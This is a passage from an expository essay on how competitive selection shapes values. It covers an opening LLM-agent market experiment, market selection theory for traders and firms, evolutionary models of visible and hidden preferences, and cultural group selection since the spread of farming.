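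Accuracy began at about 37% in every condition. After 25 rounds it averaged 94% in the first market, 10% in the second and 67% under random replacement. The increase under random replacement was not statistically significant over ten runs, but it suggests that rewriting alone may change a trait substantially, which is also the concern about the donor game. Both markets ended significantly different from the random condition, so selection must have contributed.

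Every run of the token market also ended with lower accuracy than any run of the accuracy market. These results are far more uniform than Claude's in the donor game, probably because the payoffs differ. An agent's income in these markets does not depend on how the others answer, so a good prompt has a nearly fixed advantage, whereas a generous donor's income depends on whether the others reward generosity.

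Accuracy collapsed in the token market because agents that wrote less also did less working out, and these two traits moved together in all three conditions. The market did not penalise accuracy itself. A value could be lost in the same way, without any rival value outcompeting it, if agents who held it also tended to do something that competition penalised.

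## Traders in a market and the preferences that survive

Bankruptcy also removes ordinary firms, and economists have long argued about what kind of firm survives. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, held that the economic system keeps firms that make profits and eliminates those that make losses, whatever their owners intended. In 1953 Milton Friedman made a stronger claim, known as the market selection hypothesis. He argued that businesses that happen to act like profit maximisers gain resources and expand while other businesses lose resources, so economists may assume that firms maximise profit.

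Alchian made a weaker claim. As Blume and Easley explain in *Market Competition and Selection* (2007), he thought a firm only had to do better than its actual competitors, just as a slow runner can win a race against slower ones. He also doubted that "maximum profit" could guide a choice under uncertainty, because when one plan has a higher average profit and another has a narrower spread, neither is simply the maximum.

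Uncertainty is another problem for Friedman's claim. Blume and Easley report a result by Dutta and Radner that firms which maximise the expected value of their dividends will almost surely fail eventually, while other firms have a chance of lasting forever. A dividend maximiser pays out everything above a certain reserve, and a run of losses eventually exhausts that reserve. Suppose a firm gains 1 in 60% of years and loses 1 in the others. If it never lets its reserve exceed 5, five losses in a row will bankrupt it, and the chance of that in any given five years is 1%. If it instead starts with a reserve of 5 and pays out nothing, it has an 87% chance of never going bankrupt. Its owners would then receive nothing, but a firm could pay out a small part of each gain and still have a chance of lasting forever.

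### Who keeps their wealth

The most exact results concern traders rather than firms. In the standard model, traders live forever. They differ in their beliefs about what will happen, their discount factor β (like δ in the repeated games above) and their payoff function, which is the benefit they get from each amount they consume. The total amount available to consume stays within fixed limits. Markets are complete, meaning traders can bet on every possible event, for example by buying a claim that pays 1 if a coin lands heads and nothing otherwise.

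In *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, Sandroni (2000) let traders choose how much to save and found that, among equally patient traders, accurate forecasters drive out the rest. In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, Blume and Easley (2006) showed more generally that survival depends only on discount factors and beliefs. Traders who do not survive "vanish", meaning their consumption falls towards zero.

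When events are independent, as with repeated coin tosses, each trader has a survival index. Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, define it as

survival index = log β − Σ p log(p/q)

where p is the true probability of an outcome, q is the probability the trader gives it, and the sum runs over all outcomes. The sum is called relative entropy and measures the error in the trader's beliefs. It is zero if they are correct and positive otherwise. Every trader whose index is below the highest vanishes.

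Suppose the coin is fair. Trader A knows this, while trader B is more patient but thinks heads is more likely. The table shows two versions of B.

| Trader | β | Believed chance of heads | log β | Error in beliefs | Survival index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98 | 50% | −0.0202 | 0 | −0.0202 |
| B, badly mistaken | 0.99 | 60% | −0.0101 | 0.0204 | −0.0305 |
| B, slightly mistaken | 0.99 | 55% | −0.0101 | 0.0050 | −0.0151 |

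B vanishes if B believes the chance of heads is 60%, but if B believes it is 55%, A vanishes, even though A is right about the coin. With these discount factors, B wins whenever B believes the chance of heads is between about 43% and 57%. The price of a claim on heads then moves towards B's belief and stays wrong.

When payoffs are logarithmic, each trader consumes a share 1 − β of their wealth every period and bets the rest in proportion to their beliefs. Suppose A and the badly mistaken B each start with 100. A consumes 2 and bets 49 on each side, while B consumes 1 and bets 59.4 on heads and 39.6 on tails. The winning bets split the total of 197 in proportion to their size, so A has 89 and B has 108 after heads, while A has 109 and B has 88 after tails. After one head and one tail, the ratio of A's wealth to B's is about 2% higher than at the start. With the slightly mistaken B, it is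 about 1% lower.

Luck can hide these differences for a long time. A typically has 99 times as much wealth as the badly mistaken B after about 450 tosses, but even then there is a 14% chance that B is richer. If the traders bet once a year, reaching even that point takes about 450 years.

### Why attitude to risk drops out

A trader's attitude to risk is part of the payoff function. To see why it doesn't affect survival, consider marginal payoffs, the benefits that A and B would get from one more unit of consumption. In complete markets, people trade until no exchange could benefit them both. After t tosses, that gives

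(B's marginal payoff)/(A's marginal payoff) = constant × (β of A/β of B)ᵗ × (P of A/P of B)

where each P is the probability that the trader originally gave to the exact sequence of tosses that occurred. On average, the logarithm of the right-hand side grows each period by A's survival index minus B's.

If A's index is higher, the ratio therefore rises without limit. A cannot consume more than the limited total supply, so A's marginal payoff cannot fall to zero. B's marginal payoff must therefore rise without limit, which happens only as B's consumption approaches zero. The payoff functions affect only how quickly B's consumption falls.

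Market selection can lose information because it depends on the accuracy of each trader's beliefs separately. Suppose a coin is fair, and three equally patient traders put the chance of heads at 40%, 58% and 60%. The average of 40% and 60% is exactly right, but the trader who believes 58% has the smallest error and ends up with all the wealth. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* describes this loss of information in existing models and looks for conditions that avoid it, by letting some traders' beliefs depend on the market consensus.

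When the only traders are those who believe in 40% and 60%, they have the same index and neither vanishes. The ratio of their wealth wanders, and each trader repeatedly comes close to owning everything, then loses nearly all of it. This differs from drift in a finite population, which ends when one type dies out, because a trader in this model can always recover.

### Patience, accuracy and purpose

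This market selects for patience and accuracy, but not for what traders ultimately want to do with their wealth. If one trader wants to build temples and another wants to race yachts, but they have the same discount factor, the same beliefs and logarithmic payoffs, the ratio of their wealth never changes. So patient and accurate traders win from any starting point, but the division of wealth among those who are equally patient and accurate depends on what they started with. The strategy-stealing assumption is that competition in general is neutral between purposes in this way.

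Some purposes require patience and others rule it out. A foundation that wants to feed people who are hungry today has to spend its money soon, whereas one that wants to help people in the distant future can let its fund grow. Suppose the two start with equal funds and make the same investments, but the first spends 2% of its fund each year and the second spends 1%. After about 450 years, the second will have 99 times as much as the first. Spending early may have been the best way for the first foundation to do what it wanted, but its values still lose influence over what happens later.

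Refusing to bet can also affect whether a trader survives. Blume and Easley describe work by Condie on traders who consider a range of beliefs and plan for the worst of them. If the economy's total supply is certain, these cautious traders can survive alongside traders with accurate beliefs by not betting. If the total fluctuates, someone has to bear that risk and earns a reward for it. A cautious trader who refuses the risk gives up the reward, and one who takes on some of the risk behaves like someone with mistaken beliefs. Either way, cautious traders vanish if a rival has correct beliefs, even when the truth lies well inside the range they consider.

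### Growing economies and missing markets

Payoff functions matter again if the economy keeps growing. For payoffs of the form cᵏ/k, where c is consumption and k is less than 1, the survival index gains a term equal to k times the growth rate. (The logarithm is the case k = 0.) Suppose growth is 2% a period, A has k = −1 and the badly mistaken B has logarithmic payoffs. A's index falls from −0.0202 to −0.0402, while B's stays at −0.0305, so B now wins.

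A's payoff function flattens more quickly as consumption rises, so A gains less from extra consumption in a richer future and consumes more now, as an impatient trader would. A's share of total consumption tends to zero, but because the economy is growing, the amount A consumes still grows by about 1.5% a period.

Incomplete markets can reverse the result even without growth. Blume and Easley construct an example in which two equally patient buyers can invest in only one asset, which doubles their money every period. One of them knows this, and the other thinks it will triple. Given their payoff function, the best fraction of wealth to save is the expected growth multiple divided by eight, so the accurate buyer saves two-eighths and the optimist saves three-eighths. Both earn the same return, but because the optimist saves more, the ratio of the optimist's wealth to the accurate buyer's rises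 by half every period. If they start with equal wealth, the accurate buyer's share falls to 2.5% after nine periods and continues towards zero.

The accurate buyer cannot profit from the optimist's mistake, because no asset pays only when the optimist is wrong. In a complete market, the optimist would vanish instead.

The result also depends on the payoff function. If the function flattened faster than a logarithm, people who expected a high return would save less, and the optimist would lose. With logarithmic payoffs, expected returns don't affect saving, and Sandroni found that accurate traders with these payoffs keep their advantage in incomplete markets. Preferences can therefore affect who survives by changing how much people save.

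These examples show that selection can fail, but not how often it does. Blume and Easley wrote in 2007 that the connection between market structure and market selection was poorly understood. Still, people can't buy claims on most of the events that affect their lives, so the theorem for complete markets describes an unusual case.

### When selection changes the conditions

In many markets, unlike in a coin toss, the facts that traders try to predict depend partly on which traders have the most wealth. *Market Selection with an Endogenous State* (Norman, 2020) studies this case with equally patient traders who have logarithmic payoffs. Under the paper's assumptions, the traders' shares of consumption follow the replicator equation, where the fitness of a belief is the probability it assigned to what actually happened.

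In one of his examples, one trader thinks that event 0 has a 60% chance each period, and another thinks that event 1 does. Event 0 actually has a 60% chance when the first trader has at least half of consumption and a 40% chance otherwise, so each trader is right while having the larger share. An early lead tends to grow, as in the stag hunt, although luck can reverse it. If event 0 happens first, the first trader wins on average, while starting with event 1 favours the second trader.

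Policy can remove this dependence on starting conditions. In another of Norman's examples, expectations help determine inflation, and the economy can settle either at the inflation target or in a slump with interest rates stuck at zero. A plausible form of inflation targeting makes the slump unstable, so market selection leads the economy to the target.

Prices can have a similar effect on firms. *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* (Blume and Easley, 2002) studies firms that can grow only by reinvesting their own earnings. Among firms with the same technology and equally patient owners, profit maximisers drive out the rest. But when a firm grows, its extra output lowers the price of its product, so each firm's profitability depends on the size of every other firm.

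Suppose two profit-maximising firms turn the same input into different mixes of goods x and y. For each unit of input, firm 1 makes 1 unit of x and 0.1 of y, while firm 2 makes 0.001 of x and 1 of y. Buyers want the goods together, like left and right shoes. If firm 1 has too much of the capital, there is more x than buyers want, the price of x collapses and firm 1 loses money. Then y becomes too plentiful, and firm 2 loses money instead.

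If buyers can easily substitute one good for the other, these swings die out. If they can't, the swings continue forever and may become chaotic. In one such case in the model, firm 1's share of the capital goes from 60% to 40%, then 81%, then 33%. A share of 53% would stay constant, but any small departure from it would grow.

Blume and Easley then add two less efficient firms to a slightly altered version of the example. One of them makes 0.3 of x and 0.7 of y from a unit of input, less than the 0.335 of x and 0.73 of y that firms 1 and 2 would make if they split that unit 30 to 70. But when buyers want the goods in nearly fixed proportions, the two inefficient firms drive out both efficient ones. A newcomer with firm 1's method loses its money even if it starts with a third of the capital. The inefficient firms probably survive because each makes a more balanced mix of goods, so it loses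 less when one price collapses. If firms 1 and 2 merged, they could divide their capital sensibly and drive the others out.

Outside investors may not correct such failures by moving money to the most profitable firms. In another example, an informed investor forecasts the prices that would hold if everyone forecast correctly, while a mistaken investor always puts 87.5% of their money into firm 1's technology and the rest into an inefficient one. The informed investor ends up with all the wealth only if they start with more than about 99.94% of it. If they start with less, the mistaken investor's share can grow, and the informed investor's share may keep fluctuating between about 38% and 71%. Blume and Easley chose the informed investor's rule for dividing money between firms to produce this result. Under other rules, the informed investor could end up with all the wealth from any starting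 share.

The informed investor's forecasts are wrong because they would be correct only if everyone shared them. An investor who also predicted the effects of other people's mistakes would win if all investors were equally patient and had logarithmic payoffs. Blume and Easley think it unreasonable to assume that a competitive market contains such an investor. In smaller contests, where competitors do respond to one another's motives, a visible bias can even be an advantage, as Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel argue in *What to Maximize if You Must* (2003).

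## Competitors who can see each other's preferences

When two firms watch each other, a bias can raise a firm's profit because the rival's reaction more than makes up for the loss the bias causes directly. Economists study this with models in which preferences evolve. Agents act on their own preferences, but selection depends only on material payoff, such as profit or offspring. A taste for fairness, revenge or sheer size spreads if the people who have it earn more than average, whether or not they were trying to.

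In *Homo Moralis*, Alger and Weibull (2012) credit Güth and Yaari with pioneering this approach in 1992. The approach suits the question of values better than models that treat each type as a fixed strategy, because an agent with one preference can act differently towards different opponents.

### Why a visible bias can pay

Suppose two firms sell the same product and have no costs. If they produce q₁ and q₂, the price is 1 − q₁ − q₂. Each manager cares about profit but may also value output for its own sake, with weight t, so manager 1 maximises

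(1 − q₁ − q₂)q₁ + t₁q₁

The best choice is q₁ = (1 + t₁ − q₂)/2. If each manager knows the other's t, solving for both outputs gives

q₁ = (1 + 2t₁ − t₂)/3

and the same for firm 2 with the labels swapped. Two managers who care only about profit (t = 0) produce 1/3 each, the price is 1/3, and each firm earns 1/9, or about 0.111.

If firm 1 instead has a manager with t = 1/4, it produces 1/2, firm 2 cuts back to 1/4, and the price falls to 1/4. Firm 1 earns 0.125 and firm 2 earns 0.0625. The manager who cares less about profit earns more of it because the rival expects high output from firm 1 and produces less.

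A manager who cared only about profit could not get this result by announcing an output of 1/2. Once the rival had cut back to 1/4, the most profitable output would be 3/8, so the rival would have no reason to believe the announcement. The biased manager does prefer 1/2, so the bias works as a commitment, an idea that Heifetz and colleagues trace to Thomas Schelling's 1960 work. This is a problem for the strategy-stealing assumption, because the winning strategy here includes visibly wanting something other than profit.

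An owner who wants only profit can sometimes get around the problem by hiring a manager who values output for its own sake, as long as the rival can see whom the owner hired and knows that the manager has no secret instructions. Competition then selects among managers' preferences and leaves the owner's goals unchanged.

These results depend on the rival seeing the bias. If firm 2 wrongly takes manager 1 for a profit maximiser, it keeps producing 1/3, and the manager with t = 1/4 earns only 0.095. A hidden bias lowers profit by t²/4, whereas a visible one changes it by (t − 2t²)/9. For a bias of 0.01, the hidden loss is 0.000025 and the visible gain is about 0.0011. The gain is larger because a small departure from the best choice barely lowers profit, while the rival's response to it can raise profit by much more.

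### Selection settles on one bias

Firm 1's profit when both biases are visible is

(1 + 2t₁ − t₂)(1 − t₁ − t₂)/9

which is highest at t₁ = (1 − t₂)/4. Suppose a large population of managers starts with every value of t from 0 to 1/2, meets in random pairs, and grows or shrinks according to profit. Against any rival in that range, the most profitable t lies between 1/8 and 1/4. Managers below 1/8 earn less than those at 1/8 whomever they meet, and managers above 1/4 earn less than those at 1/4, so both groups die out. Against the survivors, the most profitable t lies between 0.188 and 0.219, and after another round between 0.195 and 0.203. The band closes in on t = 1/5.

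Each firm then produces 2/5 and earns 2/25, or 0.08, compared with 0.111 when everyone cared only about profit. The profit maximisers cannot recover because of what they earn against each kind of rival.

| | rival has t = 0 | rival has t = 1/5 |
|---|---|---|
| Manager with t = 0 earns | 0.111 | 0.071 |
| Manager with t = 1/5 earns | 0.124 | 0.080 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma in which the managers' values take the place of moves. Whatever the initial mix, competition converges on one value other than profit maximisation, and every firm ends up poorer. Customers gain, since the price falls from 1/3 to 1/5. With more rivals, firms lose a larger share of their profit. For ten firms in each market, the same calculation gives a smaller surviving bias, 9/101, but the firms lose 88% of the profit that ten unbiased firms would earn, compared with 28% for two firms.

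Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007) prove convergence for duopolies with less closely matched products in *The dynamic evolution of preferences*. They also interpret t as a belief. A manager who wrongly thinks the price is 1.2 − q₁ − q₂ behaves exactly like one who values output with a weight of 0.2. So selection can favour optimists over people who judge the market correctly, which is the reverse of what happens among traders in complete markets.

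### How far this generalises

Biased preferences can be an advantage beyond the case of two firms facing a straight-line demand curve. In *What to Maximize if You Must*, Heifetz and colleagues prove that in almost every game, and for almost every family of biases, some degree of the bias benefits the player who has it. At an equilibrium, a slight change in a player's own action has no first-order effect on that player's payoff, but the opponent's response almost always does. So in these games, a population cannot converge to pure payoff maximisation under any process in which higher-earning types grow faster.

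The theorem assumes that players see each other's preferences perfectly and choose from a continuous range of actions, and that their equilibrium choices do not lie at the edge of that range. It also assumes that the equilibria are isolated from one another. This last condition excludes infinitely repeated games, where the folk theorem gives a continuum of equilibria and nobody can say which one a small bias would lead to. Even where the theorem applies, it establishes only that unbiased players do not take over. The population might settle on one bias or several, or never settle.

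Heifetz and colleagues need stronger conditions to get a single limit. Every pair of preferences must lead to exactly one equilibrium, and repeatedly eliminating preferences that do worse than some other preference against every remaining rival must leave only one, as it did in the duopoly. They also show how to predict the direction of the surviving bias. In the duopoly, a rival's output hurts a firm, and a firm that produces more makes its rival produce less, so a bias towards producing more is an advantage. In an arms race, a rival's weapons also hurt a country, but buying more weapons makes the rival buy more too, so the surviving bias would be towards restraint.

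The limit also depends on which biases can arise. Let the price of firm 1's product be 1 − q₁ − bq₂, where b measures how much the rival's output lowers it, and suppose managers differ in how much weight they give to the rival's profit. Selection settles on a weight of −b/(2 + b). If b is 1/4, the weight is −1/9, which is mild spite. If b is −0.4, so that each firm's output raises the price the other can charge, the weight is +1/4, which is altruism. Heifetz and colleagues prove convergence only for b between −1/2 and 2/5, but for identical products (b = 1), no other weight can invade a population with a weight of −1/3. Firms whose managers have this weight earn 0.094, while firms whose managers are biased toward output earn 0.080. Each kind of variation has a single winner, so the final values depend on whether the first biases to appear concern output or rivals.

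### Newcomers who recognise one another

A wider choice of preferences can undo the duopoly result. For example, a manager might care only about matching the rival's output. Against a manager with t = 1/5, this copier produces 2/5 and earns 0.08, the same as the established managers. But when two copiers meet, any equal outputs are an equilibrium. If they settle on 1/4 each, they split the monopoly profit, earning 0.125 each, so copiers spread. Heifetz and colleagues' conditions exclude copiers because two of them have many equilibria.

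No rival can earn more than 0.125 against a copier, since the two always produce the same amount. But a population of copiers is still vulnerable to drift. Managers who mildly dislike output (t = −1/4) also produce 1/4 in such a population and earn the same 0.125, so their numbers can rise by chance. Once they exceed two-ninths of the population, a profit maximiser earns more than average and spreads. None of these preferences is therefore permanently stable when copiers are allowed. Similarly, unconditional cooperators in a population of tit-for-tat players make it possible for defectors to spread.

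In *Evolution of Preferences* (2007), Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya studied games with a finite number of moves and allowed players almost any preference. They found that when preferences are visible, a stable population must play efficiently, meaning that no other strategy, if everyone used it, would give its members a higher payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, selfish players defect and earn 1. Suppose newcomers want to cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors. They also earn 1 against selfish players, but they can recognise one another, cooperate and earn 3, so mutual defection is unstable.

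The same thing can happen to the merchants who all traded alone for 3 when they could have invested together for 4. Recognisable newcomers who trade alone when they meet established merchants, but invest when they meet one another, earn at least as much as anyone else. Visible preferences therefore remove the worse of the two stable conventions. They don't select a single value, because many different preferences would lead people to invest with those who invest.

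This kind of result identifies populations that resist invasion, but Heifetz and colleagues object that it cannot show whether competition would ever produce such a population. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* argues that admitting other kinds of strategy undermines earlier claims that concern for others can be stable, but adds that newcomers may find such strategies difficult to learn and carry out. If the difficulty is great enough, simple biases could survive after all.

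### Hidden, glimpsed and faked preferences

When nobody can see anyone's preferences and people meet at random, a person's bias has no effect on how others behave. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya found that a stable population must then play a Nash equilibrium of the material game, as if everyone cared only about payoff. An equilibrium is stable if all players use the same strategy and any one of them would lose by switching. In the prisoner's dilemma, only defection is stable. For the merchants, both conventions are stable, so the outcome is path dependent, which it was not when preferences were visible.

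In most real cases, preferences are partly visible, and the requirements of efficiency and Nash equilibrium can then conflict. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation is efficient, but the only Nash equilibrium is mutual defection. Heifetz and colleagues note that a stable population may not exist when preferences are partly visible. The merchants don't face this conflict, since investing together satisfies both requirements.

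Seeing another player's preferences can matter even if it happens rarely. Suppose newcomers in the prisoner's dilemma defect by default but recognise each other in one meeting out of a hundred, and cooperate when they do. They lose nothing against the selfish majority and average 1.02 with one another. But *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"* (Pardo, 2017) shows that if a signal of preferences is almost uninformative, every strict Nash equilibrium is stable, however often players receive the signal. This is probably because newcomers who relied on it would often cooperate with defectors by mistake.

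In the duopoly, where managers differ only in how much they value output, partial visibility does not prevent convergence. If a fraction ρ of meetings hide both managers' preferences, selection settles on

t = 2(1 − ρ)/(10 − ρ)

The surviving bias is 0.105 when it is hidden in half of meetings and 0.022 when it is hidden in nine in ten. The same formula applies if every bias is visible but a fraction ρ of decisions involve no rival, so that in those decisions the bias can only waste money. The surviving bias shrinks steadily as visibility or rivalry declines, and reaches zero only when one of them is gone.

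A manager would do best to look biased and act on profit alone. If pretending were effortless, rivals would ignore appearances and the advantage of looking biased would vanish. The economist Robert Frank has argued that pretending is often hard because people can't easily control some signs of emotion, such as blushing after a lie. Heifetz and colleagues model this by subtracting from each player's payoff c times the square of the gap between the real and the displayed bias, and again find a single limit.

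| Cost of faking, c | Real bias | Displayed bias |
|---|---|---|
| impossible to fake | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 1 | 0.163 | 0.204 |
| 0.1 | 0.062 | 0.215 |

As faking becomes easier, managers come to care mostly about profit while displaying a slightly stronger love of output. In this equilibrium the displays don't fool rivals, because everyone exaggerates and allows for others doing the same. But someone who judged managers' values by their displays would conclude that those values had barely changed.

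### When like meets like

Hidden preferences favour selfishness only if people meet at random. Relatives, neighbours and members of the same religion meet each other more often than they would by chance, and they often share values because they inherited or learned them from the same source. Let σ be the extra probability of meeting one's own type. When a type is very rare, a fraction σ of its meetings are with its own type and the rest are with the majority.

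Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, found that selection then favours a particular mixture of selfishness and morality. Write π(x, y) for the payoff from doing x when the other player does y. The people they call *homo moralis* maximise

(1 − κ)π(x, y) + κπ(x, x)

The first part is ordinary self-interest. The second is the payoff if both players did the same thing, a version of Kant's rule to act only as one could wish everyone to act. The weight κ is the degree of morality, and it is stable at κ = σ.

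A rare mutant who does x while the majority does y meets the majority with probability 1 − σ and its own kind with probability σ, so its average payoff is (1 − σ)π(x, y) + σπ(x, x). People with κ = σ already maximise this quantity, without calculating what mutants would earn, so no mutant can do better by acting differently.

In the duopoly, this gives an output of 1/(3 + σ).

| σ | Output of each firm | Profit of each firm |
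|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.111 |
| 0.2 | 0.313 | 0.117 |
| 0.5 | 0.286 | 0.122 |
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.125 |

Visible biases made the firms poorer, but hidden preferences combined with selective meeting make them richer. (The "right thing" here is right only for the two firms. When σ is 1, they behave like a perfect cartel and customers pay 1/2.)

Even when a population's values have converged on one degree of morality, its behavior can still depend on its history. If σ is 0.2, a merchant with κ = 0.2 who expects others to trade alone values investing at 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 and trading alone at 3. The merchant therefore trades alone, but would invest if others did. Investing and trading alone both remain stable conventions until σ exceeds 3/4.

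A morality of σ is not strictly stable either if every possible preference can appear. Alger and Weibull acknowledge that mutants who act just like the majority will always earn the same. With σ = 1/2, a manager who has no morals but likes producing 2/7 earns as much as a moral one. The two would produce different amounts only if demand changed.

An altruist can be such a twin. In the duopoly, managers who give weight σ to the rival's profit also produce 1/(3 + σ), so their output would not reveal which preference had evolved. The two preferences do lead to different behaviour among the merchants. If everyone else trades alone, an altruist gains nothing by investing, because the investment doesn't help a partner who trades alone, but a merchant with κ above 3/4 invests anyway. Investing pays off when σ is also above 3/4, because investors then mostly meet other investors.

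Researchers still dispute whether selection favours morality over altruism. Akdeniz, Graser and van Veelen (2020), in *Homo Moralis and regular altruists*, give a counterexample to Alger and Weibull's central result and a way to repair it. They also show that the result fails if players may randomise in equilibrium or coordinate on taking different roles. They conclude that, with randomisation, any stable preference behaves like ordinary altruism, though a stable preference may not exist.

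The answer changes again if only certain mutants can appear. Suppose the only types in the prisoner's dilemma are selfish people, who always defect, and fully moral people (κ = 1), who always cooperate. The selfish take over when σ is below 1/3, and the moral take over when it is above 1/2. Between those values, the two value systems coexist in stable proportions that don't depend on the starting mix. When σ is 0.4, for example, one-third of people are moral.

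Alger and Weibull take σ as given, but events can change who meets whom. Migration or the growth of cities could lower σ and with it the degree of morality that selection favours, while a sect that kept to itself could raise both. Two populations in the same material circumstances could then end up with different stable values because earlier events had mixed one more thoroughly.

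## Human societies since the spread of farming

Farming emerged around 12,000 years ago, and people then began to cooperate in larger and more hierarchical groups. After thousands of years of competition for land, nearly everyone lived in a farming society. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi treats this as an example of a change that competition produced and that most people would probably not have chosen.

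### How farming won

Farming feeds more people from the same land than foraging does. Suppose a valley can feed 100 foragers or 1,000 farmers. Even if each forager fights as well as three farmers, the farmers are more than three times as strong. As farming populations grew, they fought foragers for land, and the foragers had to move, die or take up farming.

Farming spread even though early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than foragers. For this health comparison, Assadi cites Larsen (1995) and Lambert (2009). Extra food can let a population grow until each person has little, so hungry farmers can still outnumber and displace well-fed foragers. Similarly, when species compete for a single nutrient, the one that can survive on the least of it wins. Jared Diamond called farming the worst mistake in human history, but Assadi objects that it can't have been a mistake, because nobody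 was in a position to choose it for humanity.

The evidence that farmers displaced foragers is less direct. Assadi cites 1991 work by Sokal and colleagues, and says only that territorial competition is a plausible interpretation of such results. How farming spread matters for values, because farmers who moved into new land would have brought their customs with them, while foragers who learned to farm could have kept many of their own. The world could therefore converge on farming but much less on anything else.

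### Energy and values

The historian Ian Morris thinks the way a society captures energy largely determines its values. As Vallinder explains in *Longtermism and Cultural Evolution*, Morris argues that farming replaced egalitarian values with ones that accept hierarchy, because the new values suited societies that relied on large-scale cooperation and long-term planning. If so, societies that began with different values would develop similar ones once they farmed, and their values would shift in similar ways again when they switched to fossil fuels. A society's history would mainly affect when it made each switch.

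Evidence about the plough only partly fits this view. Ploughing takes more physical strength than other methods of farming, and so encouraged men and women to do different work. Vallinder reports a finding by Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn (2013) that societies that traditionally relied more on the plough still have more unequal gender norms today. This supports Morris in that a way of producing food shaped values. But those values have outlasted that way of life, and societies that now get their energy from the same sources differ because their ancestors farmed differently.

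Morris could reply that the old norms are disappearing slowly. Whether that is plausible depends on how fast customs change. Researchers can estimate this by recording which customs each society has and working out how often a custom must have changed along the branches of a family tree of the societies' languages. *Cultural Phylogenetics of the Tupi Language Family in Lowland South America* finds an average of 3.0 changes per 10,000 years across 11 customs. The median of 48 earlier estimates, from the Austronesian, Bantu and Indo-European language families, is 2.9. At that rate, a custom has about a 75% chance of surviving a thousand years unchanged.

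Some customs change much faster. Among Austronesian societies, the estimated rate of change from couples living with the wife's family to living with the husband's is 20.1 per 10,000 years, and the rate in the other direction is 8.0. If those rates stayed constant, couples would eventually live with the husband's family in about 72% of societies, whatever the starting mix. After a thousand years, only about 6% of any initial difference in that share between two large sets of societies would remain. If a custom instead changed at a rate of 1 per 10,000 years in each direction, 82% of the difference would remain after a thousand years and 14% after ten thousand.

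Starting conditions could therefore affect some customs for as long as people have farmed, even if their influence eventually disappears. The estimates are rough because they assume that customs are passed down along with languages and that rates of change stay constant for thousands of years.

### Selection between groups

Energy also doesn't determine which norms a farming society enforces. In the models of repeated dealings, punishment can keep almost any norm stable within a group, including a harmful one. Vallinder follows Boyd and Richerson in arguing that cooperative norms became widespread because of competition between groups.

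In the merchant example, towns where everyone invests (norm A) are richer than towns where everyone trades alone (norm B), but a few newcomers to either kind of town do best by adopting the local norm. Migration therefore does not erase the difference between the towns, as long as newcomers adapt faster than they arrive. Norm A spreads if richer towns survive longer or found more new towns.

In the merchants' case, selection within each town protects whichever norm is already common, so it does not oppose competition between towns. This avoids the usual objection to explaining altruism by competition between groups, which is that altruists who get nothing in return lose ground inside every group, so competition between groups has to outweigh selection within them.

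Besides war, Vallinder, following Joseph Henrich, describes four ways a group's norms can spread: the group may survive hardship better, attract more migrants, have more children or inspire imitation. Early Christianity may have benefited from at least two of these. The sociologist Rodney Stark argued that Christians cared for one another during epidemics, which raised their survival rates, and that their ban on killing infant girls helped them to have more children. By his estimate, they grew from 1,000 people in AD 40 to 34 million in AD 350. That is about 40% a decade, too slow for most people to notice from one year to the next.

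### How long it takes

Selection that works by destroying groups is slow. *Cultural extinction in evolutionary perspective* reports an estimate by Soltis, Boyd and Richerson (1995) that 10% of clans among New Guinea's small-scale farmers went extinct every 25 years.

Suppose groups without a useful norm die out at this rate, groups with it never die out, and the survivors fill the empty land in proportion to their numbers. The ratio of groups with the norm to groups without it then grows by a factor of 1/0.9 every 25 years. For the norm to spread from 10% of groups to 90%, this ratio must rise from 1/9 to 9, a factor of 81, which takes about 1,040 years. If the norm only halves the risk of extinction, the spread takes about twice as long.

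A useful norm can spread much faster through copying than through group extinction, because a group does not have to die out before its norm can change. Suppose each group without the norm has a 5% chance each year of comparing itself with another group chosen at random, and adopts the norm if that group has it.

| How the norm spreads | Time from 10% to 90% of groups | Share of groups after 100 years |
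|---|---|---|
| Groups with it never die out | 1,040 years | 14% |
| Groups with it die out half as often | 2,030 years | 12% |
| Groups copy it from one another | 88 years | 94% |

The 5% is an invented figure, and real groups may find copying harder than this because they first have to see what their neighbours are doing. *Evidence of cultural group selection in territorial lobstering in Maine* contrasts radio antennas, which the crews of other boats can see and imitate, with a good bookkeeping system, which they can't. The bookkeeping system might spread only because groups without it fail. Many values, like bookkeeping, are hard to see from outside. Outsiders can copy a successful country's constitution, but the country's success may depend on habits that aren't written in it.

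The merchants of a B town would also have to change norms together, so it may take a ruler, a council or a migration of like-minded people to establish the better one.

When a group loses a war, its surviving members often join the winners, so a clan can become extinct while most of its people live on. If enough of them join, the winners can end up adopting the losers' norm. Suppose 300 merchants who follow A conquer a town and absorb 80 people who follow B. A's followers are then 79% of the total, above the three-quarters threshold, so everyone ends up with A. If they absorb 120, the share is 71% and everyone ends up with B. The winners could prevent this by forcing the newcomers to conform or by admitting them gradually.

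### Doubts about selection on culture

A norm found everywhere may have spread by chance rather than because it was useful. *Modeling Effects of Local Extinctions on Culture Change and Diversity* simulates groups whose customs make no difference to their survival. When local groups frequently die out, the variety of customs still falls, because fewer lineages contribute to later generations. The same number of extinctions could therefore spread a useful norm or one that was just lucky. Telling the two apart requires knowing whether groups with the norm survived more often than groups without it.

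*Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* describes a more basic doubt raised by the philosopher Kim Sterelny. He argues that people usually learn from many others and from their own experience, so a custom, unlike a gene, has no clear parent. A useful variant may therefore be diluted before selection can act on it.

Sterelny's objection is stronger against selection among individuals than against selection among groups. A child who learns from fifty adults has no single cultural parent, but if nearly all of them follow the same norm, the child will probably follow it too. People also tend to copy the majority more than in proportion to its size. Vallinder cites work by Boyd and Henrich for the claim that this tendency can maintain stable differences between groups. The norm then descends through the group, though not through any family. The objection is stronger where people learn from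 many groups at once, as they increasingly do.

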